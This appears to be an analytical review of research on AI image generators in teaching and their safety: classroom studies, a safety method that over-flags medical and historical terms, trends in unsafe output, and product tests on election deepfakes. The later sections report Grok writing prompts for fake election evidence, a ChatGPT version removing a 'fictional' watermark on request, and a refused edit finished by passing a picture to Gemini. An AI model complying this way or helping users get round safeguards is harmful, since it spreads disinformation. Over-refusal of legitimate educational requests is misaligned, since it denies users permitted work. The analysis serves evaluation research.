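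In *Multimodal instruction with AI-generated images for noun retention*, Ye and Yan (2026) measured how well forty Chinese college students learned English nouns. The students studied 200 nouns from text alone and another 200 with generated pictures, and took tests immediately afterwards and 48 hours later. They did much better on the nouns with pictures. Ye and Yan point out that no group used ordinary photographs, so the benefit may come from having pictures at all. The picture lessons also had three stages, with extra example sentences. Ye and Yan say they balanced the word lists, but the published samples put "disaster" among the picture words and "calamity" among the text-only ones, and these are not equally difficult for a learner.

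Only Chahal, Sharma and Chatterjee (2026), in *Use of Expert-Validated AI-Generated Forensic Images*, compared generated pictures with conventional ones. They assigned 249 medical students in India to one or the other, alternating by roll number instead of randomising. Both groups discussed the same injury cases with the same teachers. On a 32-point test of clinical reasoning, the students who saw generated pictures averaged 25.3 and the others 23.1. After adjustment, the difference was 2.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.4), or 0.59 standard deviations, and a similar gap remained five to six weeks later.

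This is a surprisingly large benefit from changing the source of the pictures, and there are reasons to doubt it. Chahal and colleagues did not match the two sets for realism, quality or difficulty, so the generated injuries may have been clearer. Each group also had its own sessions, but the researchers analyzed the students' scores as independent. If 5% of the variation in scores came from which group's sessions a student attended, the interval would widen to roughly −0.2 to 5.0 points.

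Five experts had also screened the generated pictures, and only 62 of the 100 they rated met the standard for use in class. The result therefore does not cover pictures that pupils make and nobody checks.

None of these studies compares a tuned generator with its base model, and no other teaching study is known to do so. All the participants were college or university students, so the only evidence here about children is the news story about the Los Angeles homework.

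### Lessons about wounds and wars

Chahal and colleagues' students needed pictures of injuries, which safety-preference tuning teaches a generator to avoid. A history teacher may need a picture of a battlefield, and a biology teacher may need one of a dissection. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, studied why safety methods tend to impair responses to legitimate requests like these.

Park and colleagues worked mainly with words, not pictures. They used a language model to produce 30 harmful terms for each of seven categories, such as violence and self-harm. Other lists contained ordinary terms, such as foods and animals, and terms that were close to harmful ones but allowed. The allowed terms covered combat sports, historical conflict, action entertainment, medical emergencies, and butchery and wildlife, with 30 for each. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to separate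 the harmful terms from the ordinary ones, using only the numbers that Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder assigns to them.

The classifier caught 94.5% of harmful terms it had not seen before. It also flagged 27.0% of allowed terms on subjects close to harm, such as surgery and sieges, compared with 3.4% of ordinary terms. The text encoder therefore represents a fair amount of this allowed vocabulary similarly to harmful terms.

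The 27% figure is for isolated terms and groups surgery with boxing and butchery, so it doesn't mean that a safety method would block 27% of medical or historical requests. There was no separate list for education or art. Park and colleagues mention educational and artistic prompts only in a discussion of wider effects.

They also examined what happens when a safety method removes a fixed set of "unsafe" directions from every prompt. If e is the list of numbers for a term and the columns of U are the directions to remove, the term becomes

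e′ = e − UUᵀe.

The 210 harmful terms vary along the equivalent of about 187 directions. Removing only a few of these directions misses much of the harm, while removing many also shifts the allowed terms, most of all those closest to the harmful ones. Removing directions would work well if the harmful terms shared a few that harmless terms did not use.

Their alternative, CALM, edits a prompt only where it finds evidence of harm, and trains nothing. It uses pairs of harmful and harmless terms. For a prompt with numbers x and a pair with numbers u (harmful) and b (harmless), it computes

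m = cos(x, u) − cos(x, b),

where cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point the same way. If no category has a positive combined score, the prompt stays as it was. Otherwise CALM moves the offending words towards the harmless side and makes a similar correction during the early steps of noise removal.

On one set of prompts designed to elicit nudity, CALM cut the attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 79.7% to 7.6%, while FID on everyday captions hardly changed (24.5 to 24.7). On FLUX.1, the attacks still succeeded 43.0% of the time, down from 73.4%. The results that matter most to a teacher are those for allowed prompts that come close to harmful ones. For these, Park and colleagues show a few chosen images in which CALM keeps the requested content, but they do not measure how often it does.

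Read in order, CALM's published word lists match "massacre" with "large gathering", "execution" with "ceremony" and "autopsy" with "medical study". CALM shifts words along the average difference for a whole category rather than swapping one for the other, but a picture of a historical massacre would presumably still come out milder than the event. That may suit nine-year-olds better than a class of seventeen-year-olds, which is an argument for limits that vary with the user, like those Lei and colleagues tried. The lists also include "bleeding" as both a harmful term, under self-harm, and an allowed one, under medical emergencies.

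Commercial products can have the same problem. Wang, Song and colleagues note in their review that content restrictions affected some prompts in a test that included genital anatomy, a normal part of any medical course.

### SafeGen, a proposal for education

In *SafeGen*, Dang, Nguyen and Pham (2025) propose an image generation system for schools and universities. A classifier screens each prompt, in English or Vietnamese, and a version of Stable Diffusion generates images from those that pass. The researchers trained the classifier on about 830,000 texts, including toxic comments, fake news and Vietnamese legal documents. They fine-tuned the generator on some 65,000 pictures of animals, vehicles, flowers and people, but did no preference tuning.

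The classifier was right 82% of the time. About 88% of the texts collected for it were safe, so if the test set had the same mix, approving every text would have been right about 88% of the time while catching no harmful ones. If 25 students each made ten requests and the classifier remained 82% accurate, it would misjudge about 45 of the 250 requests.

Further training improved the generator's FID slightly, from 23.06 to 22.08. None of its six picture categories covers school material such as diagrams or historical scenes, and Dang and colleagues did not test factual accuracy. They describe the training as fairness-aware but report no measure of bias. The remaining evidence is sample prompts that the system rejected or accepted. No pupils or teachers took part, so SafeGen's value in a classroom remains untested.

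### A trial that would answer the question

A useful trial would compare the base version of one generator with two tuned versions, one trained on general preferences and the other on safety preferences, all behind the same prompt and output filters. It would randomly assign whole classes to each version, because pupils in one room see each other's screens. Neither pupils nor teachers would know which version they had.

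Suppose 40 classes of 25 pupils take part, 20 with each version. Pupils in the same class tend to get similar results, partly because they share a teacher, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 unrelated pupils. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With m pupils in each class and ρ = 0.15, the effective number of pupils is

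1000 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 1000 / (1 + 24 × 0.15) ≈ 217,

or about 109 for each version. The smallest difference that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 / 109) ≈ 0.38 standard deviations.

That is a lot to expect from a change of image generator. Adding pupils to each class would hardly help, because even with unlimited class sizes, a trial with 40 classes could not reliably detect a difference below 0.34 standard deviations. Testing pupils before the lessons would help more. If that test explained half the variation, both between and within classes, the detectable difference would fall to 0.27. To detect a difference of 0.2, the trial would need about 145 classes without the earlier test and about 72 with it. That is ambitious but not unreasonable, since *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered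 7,200 students in 55 classes, though it tested AI teaching tools rather than pictures.

The learning test should include questions about likely errors in the pictures. If a generator tends to leave out a heart valve, students should have to say how many valves the heart has, and answer again some weeks later. Subject experts should separately mark the pictures against a checklist, without knowing which version of the generator made them. At least two experts should mark each picture, given how much raters can disagree. They should also mark the pictures that teachers threw away, because a bad generator would look accurate if a careful teacher had already removed its errors.

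Prompts blocked by the prompt filter and pictures blocked by the output filter need to be counted separately. The prompt filter should block similar numbers of requests in both groups unless pupils start to word their requests differently. If the output filter blocks more pictures from one version, either that version makes more harmful pictures or its style causes more false alarms. People would have to look at the blocked pictures to find out which.

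Harmful pictures that reach pupils should be rare, which makes them hard to study in class. If the pupils in one group make six pictures each, that version produces 3,000. Should none of them be harmful, the highest true rate that is still plausible at the 95% level solves

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.1%. At that rate, a school of 1,000 pupils who made six pictures each would still see about six harmful ones. Detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% would take some 47,000 pictures from each version.

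Researchers could generate 48,000 pictures with each version of the image generator without showing any to a child. After the lessons, they would remove names from the pupils' 6,000 prompts and run each prompt through both versions with eight matching seeds and the filters off. The pictures from each version would not all be independent, since eight would come from each prompt. Adults would then check the pictures that a classifier flagged and a random sample of the rest.

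## What released systems show

Newer open-weight image generators tend to produce more unsafe pictures than older ones did when prompted for harmful content. Preference tuning became routine over the same years, so it could be one of the causes. But developers also changed their training data, text encoders and safeguards, and comparing finished models cannot show how much each change contributed.

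### Seventeen models

Friedrich and colleagues ran their test prompts through 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and used LlavaGuard to classify the pictures as safe or unsafe. The share classified as unsafe rose by about 6 percentage points per year. Nine in ten of the prompts were requests for harmful content. Many of the prompts came from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and pictures, so they resemble some real use, though not typical use.

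The rank correlation between release date and unsafe rate is moderate, at 0.58 (p = 0.015), where 1 would mean that every model was less safe than all the earlier ones. With only 17 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. The trend also combines results from ordinary prompts and prompts that seek harm. A rise of six points a year adds up to roughly 20 points over the period. Ordinary prompts make up a tenth of the test set, so they could account for at most 10 of those points. At least half of the rise, and probably nearly all of it, therefore comes from prompts that seek harm.

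### Is preference tuning a plausible cause?

Rewarding an image generator for matching the prompt should make it more likely to carry out harmful requests, as happened when InstructGPT was asked for toxic text. In the Diffusion-KTO test, training on Pick-a-Pic with DPO multiplied the odds of a flagged picture by about 1.34. The same factor would raise an unsafe rate of 16.6% to 21%. That increase is about nine months' worth of the trend, so the size of the effect is plausible too. This is only a rough guide, because the Diffusion-KTO result could be due to chance and did not come from prompts seeking harmful images.

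However, if every developer used preference tuning equally, it would make all the models less safe without making the newer ones worse than the older ones. It can contribute to the trend only if the early models lacked it or if developers have tuned later models more heavily. Both are likely, but Friedrich and colleagues do not compare the 17 models by how their developers tuned them.

Among the kinds of harm, hate and self-harm rose most steeply, while nudity stayed flat. If the trend came from a preference for sexualised pictures in the preference data, nudity should have risen too, unless developers' efforts to remove it cancelled the effect. A general improvement in following prompts fits the pattern better, since it would increase every kind of harm that developers had not specifically suppressed. That improvement comes partly from preference tuning, but also from better captions and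 text encoders.

### Unsafe pictures in the training data

A rival explanation is that newer models learned from more unsafe pictures. In a controlled experiment, Friedrich and colleagues varied the share of unsafe pictures used to train PRX, a flow-matching generator. Their original collection held 7.94 million pictures made by FLUX and Midjourney, of which LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 (1.2%) as unsafe. They trained one version of PRX without the flagged pictures. For other versions, they added copies of the flagged pictures until these made up 5% or 9.6% of the total.

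The table shows the unsafe rates on all the test prompts. The last column shows the rates after a further round of training on attractive, harmless pictures.

| Training pictures | Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe rate | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million, cleaned | 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 8 million, original | 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 8 million, with copies added | 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
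| 8 million, with copies added | 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 1 million, including all 96,000 flagged pictures | 9.6% | 26.2% | 30.2% |

Since only the training pictures differed, the experiment shows that unsafe pictures in the data cause unsafe output. Their share matters more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to an unsafe output rate of 20.6% in the large collection and 26.2% in the small one. In another run, with 0.6% unsafe pictures, training twice as long left the rate almost unchanged (18.4% and 18.8%). These effects appeared only with harm-seeking prompts, since the rate on ordinary prompts stayed near 1%.

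But contaminated data alone could hardly explain the trend across the 17 models. The effect of contamination levels off. A curve fitted to the results has a ceiling of about 27%, which is 10.6 points above the rate for cleaned data, and the trend rises by more than that in two years. The kinds of harm also differ. In the experiment, nudity and sexual content responded most consistently to contamination, while hate and self-harm showed no significant correlation with it. Among the released models, hate and self-harm rose most and nudity did not rise. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that developers filter nudity and leave other categories alone, which could explain why nudity stayed flat but not why self-harm rose.

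A larger generator was no less safe. With 3.6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the rate fell slightly, to 16.3% on cleaned data and 19.7% on the original data.

### Harm that remains after cleaning

The generator trained on cleaned data still made unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time. To check whether LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe training pictures, Friedrich and colleagues removed every picture that any of four judges flagged, which cut the cleaned collection by another 14.7%, and trained again. The rate fell only to 13.6%. When they trained on 1.5 million real web photographs that LlavaGuard had passed, the rate was 23.1%. They conclude that a generator can combine harmless elements into unsafe pictures. For example, a generator that has learned to draw people, kitchen knives and red liquid can presumably draw a stabbing.

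Some of the remaining harm depends on the text encoder. PRX normally uses T5-Gemma, which comes from a language model. Replacing it with CLIP's text encoder lowered the rate on cleaned data from 16.6% to 14.7%. SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to avoid unsafe content, lowered it to 9.6%. With the original data, the rates for the same three encoders were 20.6%, 18.5% and 13.0%. So the choice of encoder can matter more than removing the 1.2% of pictures that were unsafe.

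The trend is harder to interpret because text encoders also changed. Stable Diffusion 1.5 used CLIP's text encoder, and many later generators use language models instead. If the two-point gap between CLIP and T5-Gemma is typical, that change would make newer generators look slightly less safe even with no difference in preference tuning.

The harm does not seem to be concentrated in one easily removable part of the encoder's output. Friedrich and colleagues calculated the average difference between T5-Gemma's numbers for unsafe and safe prompts, then removed that direction from the numbers for every prompt. The unsafe rate went from 15.6% to 16.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

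### Training on attractive, harmless pictures

The table's last column shows the result most relevant to preference tuning. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each generator on Alchemist, a collection of about 3,000 pictures chosen for their looks. The unsafe rate rose for every generator, even though all four judges had rated the whole collection safe. The rate for the generator trained on cleaned data rose by 8.7 points, which made it almost as unsafe as a generator trained on data with 5% unsafe pictures and not fine-tuned on Alchemist.

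This was ordinary fine-tuning, because the generator never learned from a choice between two pictures or from a reward. But it closely resembles general-preference tuning. Diffusion-DRO, for example, learns from 500 pictures that a preference model scored highly. If a few thousand attractive pictures can raise the unsafe rate this much, tuning for attractiveness by other methods might too. Friedrich and colleagues say they have not tested reinforcement learning.

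They suggest that fine-tuning makes a generator more capable and realistic, and that this raises the unsafe rate whatever the new pictures show. Other results in their paper fit this less well. The larger generator was no less safe, as described above. During the original training on cleaned data, the unsafe rate also fell from 33.5% after 25,000 steps to 15.6% after 100,000, while the pictures were presumably getting better. (Half-formed bodies early in training may have fooled the judge.)

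Damage to the pictures might also have contributed to the rise. The original fine-tuning ran through the small collection about 1,600 times. When Friedrich and colleagues repeated it on other hardware with the SafeCLIP version, the pictures were full of visual errors that caused the judge to flag them. They then cut the training to a twentieth of its length, and the rate still rose by 8.7 points with T5-Gemma and 9.4 with SafeCLIP. This result makes damage a less likely explanation, though having people check the flagged pictures would be a better test.

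There was also no comparison with harmless pictures that were plain or ugly, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning of any kind raises the rate or only fine-tuning on pictures selected for their looks.

Friedrich's affiliations include Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX and supplied some of the computing. The company has an interest in how people interpret the trend, and the paper's remark that rising rates need not reflect weaker safeguards would suit any developer. This interest matters less for the controlled experiment, because the team has released its models, pictures and safety labels to other researchers, who can check the results.

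### What developers reward and what they filter

Developers' documents are a more direct way to find out whether preference tuning covers harm. The table compares Alibaba's technical report on Qwen-Image-2.0 with OpenAI's safety documents, including the *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card.

| System | How the developer's document deals with harm |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Rewards for fit, aesthetics and portraits, with none described for harmlessness |
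| GPT-4o image generation | Filters, plus refusals by the chat model |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | Filters on the prompt, on uploaded pictures and on the finished picture |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | The same foundations with added safeguards, plus classifiers that help keep explicit content out of the training data |

Alibaba's report describes how the company improved its model, so the lack of a harmlessness reward does not prove that Alibaba did nothing about safety. It could have cleaned the training data or put filters around its own service. But the report does show that Qwen-Image-2.0 was tuned on general preferences, so any reduction in harmful pictures from that tuning would be a side effect of rewarding images that match the prompt and look good.

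OpenAI's filters work whether or not the generator has had any safety training. OpenAI says that Images 2.5 needed added safeguards because more capable models bring new risks. It has since published a card for Images 2.6. According to its *Deployment safety* page, the card covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and how pictures are marked to show their origin.

Open-weight models have to rely more on training, because users can run them without filters. Friedrich and colleagues warn that a developer may aim to prevent only illegal pictures. That developer's model could meet this standard and still do badly on a test that counts pictures of gore, weapons and disasters as unsafe.

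### Fake election pictures

Tests of complete products show what users can get, including deceptive pictures that classifiers for nudity or violence would miss. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked chatbots and image tools for pictures that would support familiar false claims about voting. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes some of the results, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive that never took place, and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters.

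All six image generators tested in the spring produced fake election material, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). When the Brennan Center repeated the test in October, one company's generator was much safer, two made convincing fakes easier to create, and the other three had changed little. These results are more mixed than the title of the Brennan Center's own article, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026), suggests.

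The three companies that changed did so in different ways.

| Product | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasional realistic fakes | Cartoons instead of realistic fakes |
| Gemini | Visible watermark | More realistic pictures, with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |

Some of these changes look like product decisions. A company can drop a visible watermark without retraining the generator. ChatGPT's move to cartoons could come from a change in the generator or from a new instruction to the chat model, which can reword a request before passing it on. OpenAI released Images 2.5 between the two rounds, with both a new generator and new safeguards, so the test cannot separate their effects. Meta AI's fake order could reflect a weaker refusal, a better generator or both.

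The chat model can matter a great deal, as an incident from the spring test shows. The slower version of ChatGPT declined to make a fake Homeland Security memo but offered one with a watermark marking it as fictional, and would not remove the watermark. The fast version removed it on request. Ahmed reports that by October the fast version drew the memo as a cartoon and the slower one refused altogether. If both versions use the same image generator, which seems likely, the spring difference had nothing to do with how OpenAI had tuned the generator.

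People can also make harmful images by combining tools from different companies. Runway, another image tool, drew someone tampering with post but showed ordinary letters instead of ballots. The researchers uploaded the picture to Gemini and asked it to add the ballots, and it did. A test of either product alone could have missed this. Most chatbots also failed to recognise AI-generated pictures, even ones they had made, so users who ask a chatbot whether a picture is real may get the wrong answer.

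The number of tools that produced at least one fake is a poor measure of how often each one fails. A tool that complied with 5% of requests would have an 87% chance of producing at least one fake in 40 attempts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's earlier *Fake Image Factories* did measure a rate. It tested Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator with 40 prompts each about the 2024 presidential election, and 41% of the 160 tests produced election disinformation. The Brennan Center used different requests, so the two studies do not show whether products have become safer since 2024.

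Tests of a company's products in the same month can reach opposite conclusions depending on the prompts. The Brennan Center found that ChatGPT had improved, but NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator made pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center's prompts were about voting and fraud, while NewsGuard's were about candidates. OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards for voting and fraud but not for candidates, or the two groups may have tested different versions of the generator.

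### Grok's rules and Grok's training

A test of xAI's chatbot Grok provides some evidence on whether product rules explain unsafe behaviour. Lawrence Norden, a Brennan Center researcher, described it in an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). The researchers asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake election evidence that anyone could paste into an image tool. Most chatbots refused. Grok wrote the prompts, with a warning that some of the material could lead to civil unrest and a note that election disinformation was not among its disallowed activities.

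Norden suspects that Grok was following its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot. The instructions, which xAI had published, prohibited help with nuclear weapons, among other activities, but not election disinformation. In later runs, Grok no longer cited these instructions but still wrote the prompts, so the gap in the rules may have made it more likely to comply without being the only cause. Because the language model wrote the prompts, the test doesn't show how xAI tuned its image generator.

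The same two competing explanations apply to the sexualised edits of photographs that people made with Grok in early 2026. Such a picture can reach people only if the generator is able to make it and the product allows the request. Weak rules can explain why Grok delivered the pictures, but the generator's ability to make them comes from training. General-preference tuning may have strengthened that ability by rewarding edits that follow instructions closely and keep the person recognisable, which people also want in harmless edits.

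If changing the rules stopped the edits, that would show that better rules could have prevented them, but not that tuning had played no part. To test whether tuning contributed, xAI would have to run the same requests through its generator before and after preference tuning, with the rules switched off, and compare how many edits sexualised the person.

### Why product tests cannot isolate tuning

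A simple formula shows the difficulty. For a set of harm-seeking requests, let a be the share that gets past the prompt filter and any refusal by the chat model. Let g be the share of those for which the generator makes an unsafe picture, and m the share of unsafe pictures that the output filter misses. The share of requests that end with an unsafe picture in front of the user is

a × g × m.

Suppose a product blocks half the requests it receives, its generator makes an unsafe picture for 40% of the rest, and its output filter misses 10% of those pictures. The product then fails on 2% of all requests. If preference tuning raises the generator's rate of unsafe pictures to 60%, but the company improves the filter so that it misses only 5% of them, the product fails on 1.5% of requests. A tester would correctly report that the product had become safer, even though its generator had become much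 less safe.

Repeating the test many times would only measure the product of the three numbers more precisely. Even if the company published a and m along with the final rate, g would describe the generator after all its training, so a change in g between two releases could come from new training data, a new text encoder or preference tuning. The chat model also rewords requests, so the prompts that reach the generator may differ between releases even when testers type the same words.

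When a model's weights are open, outsiders can remove the filters and measure g, but they also need a version from before preference tuning. Detecting a rise in the unsafe rate from 16.6% to 21%, the effect estimated above for DPO, would take only about 1,200 pictures from each version.
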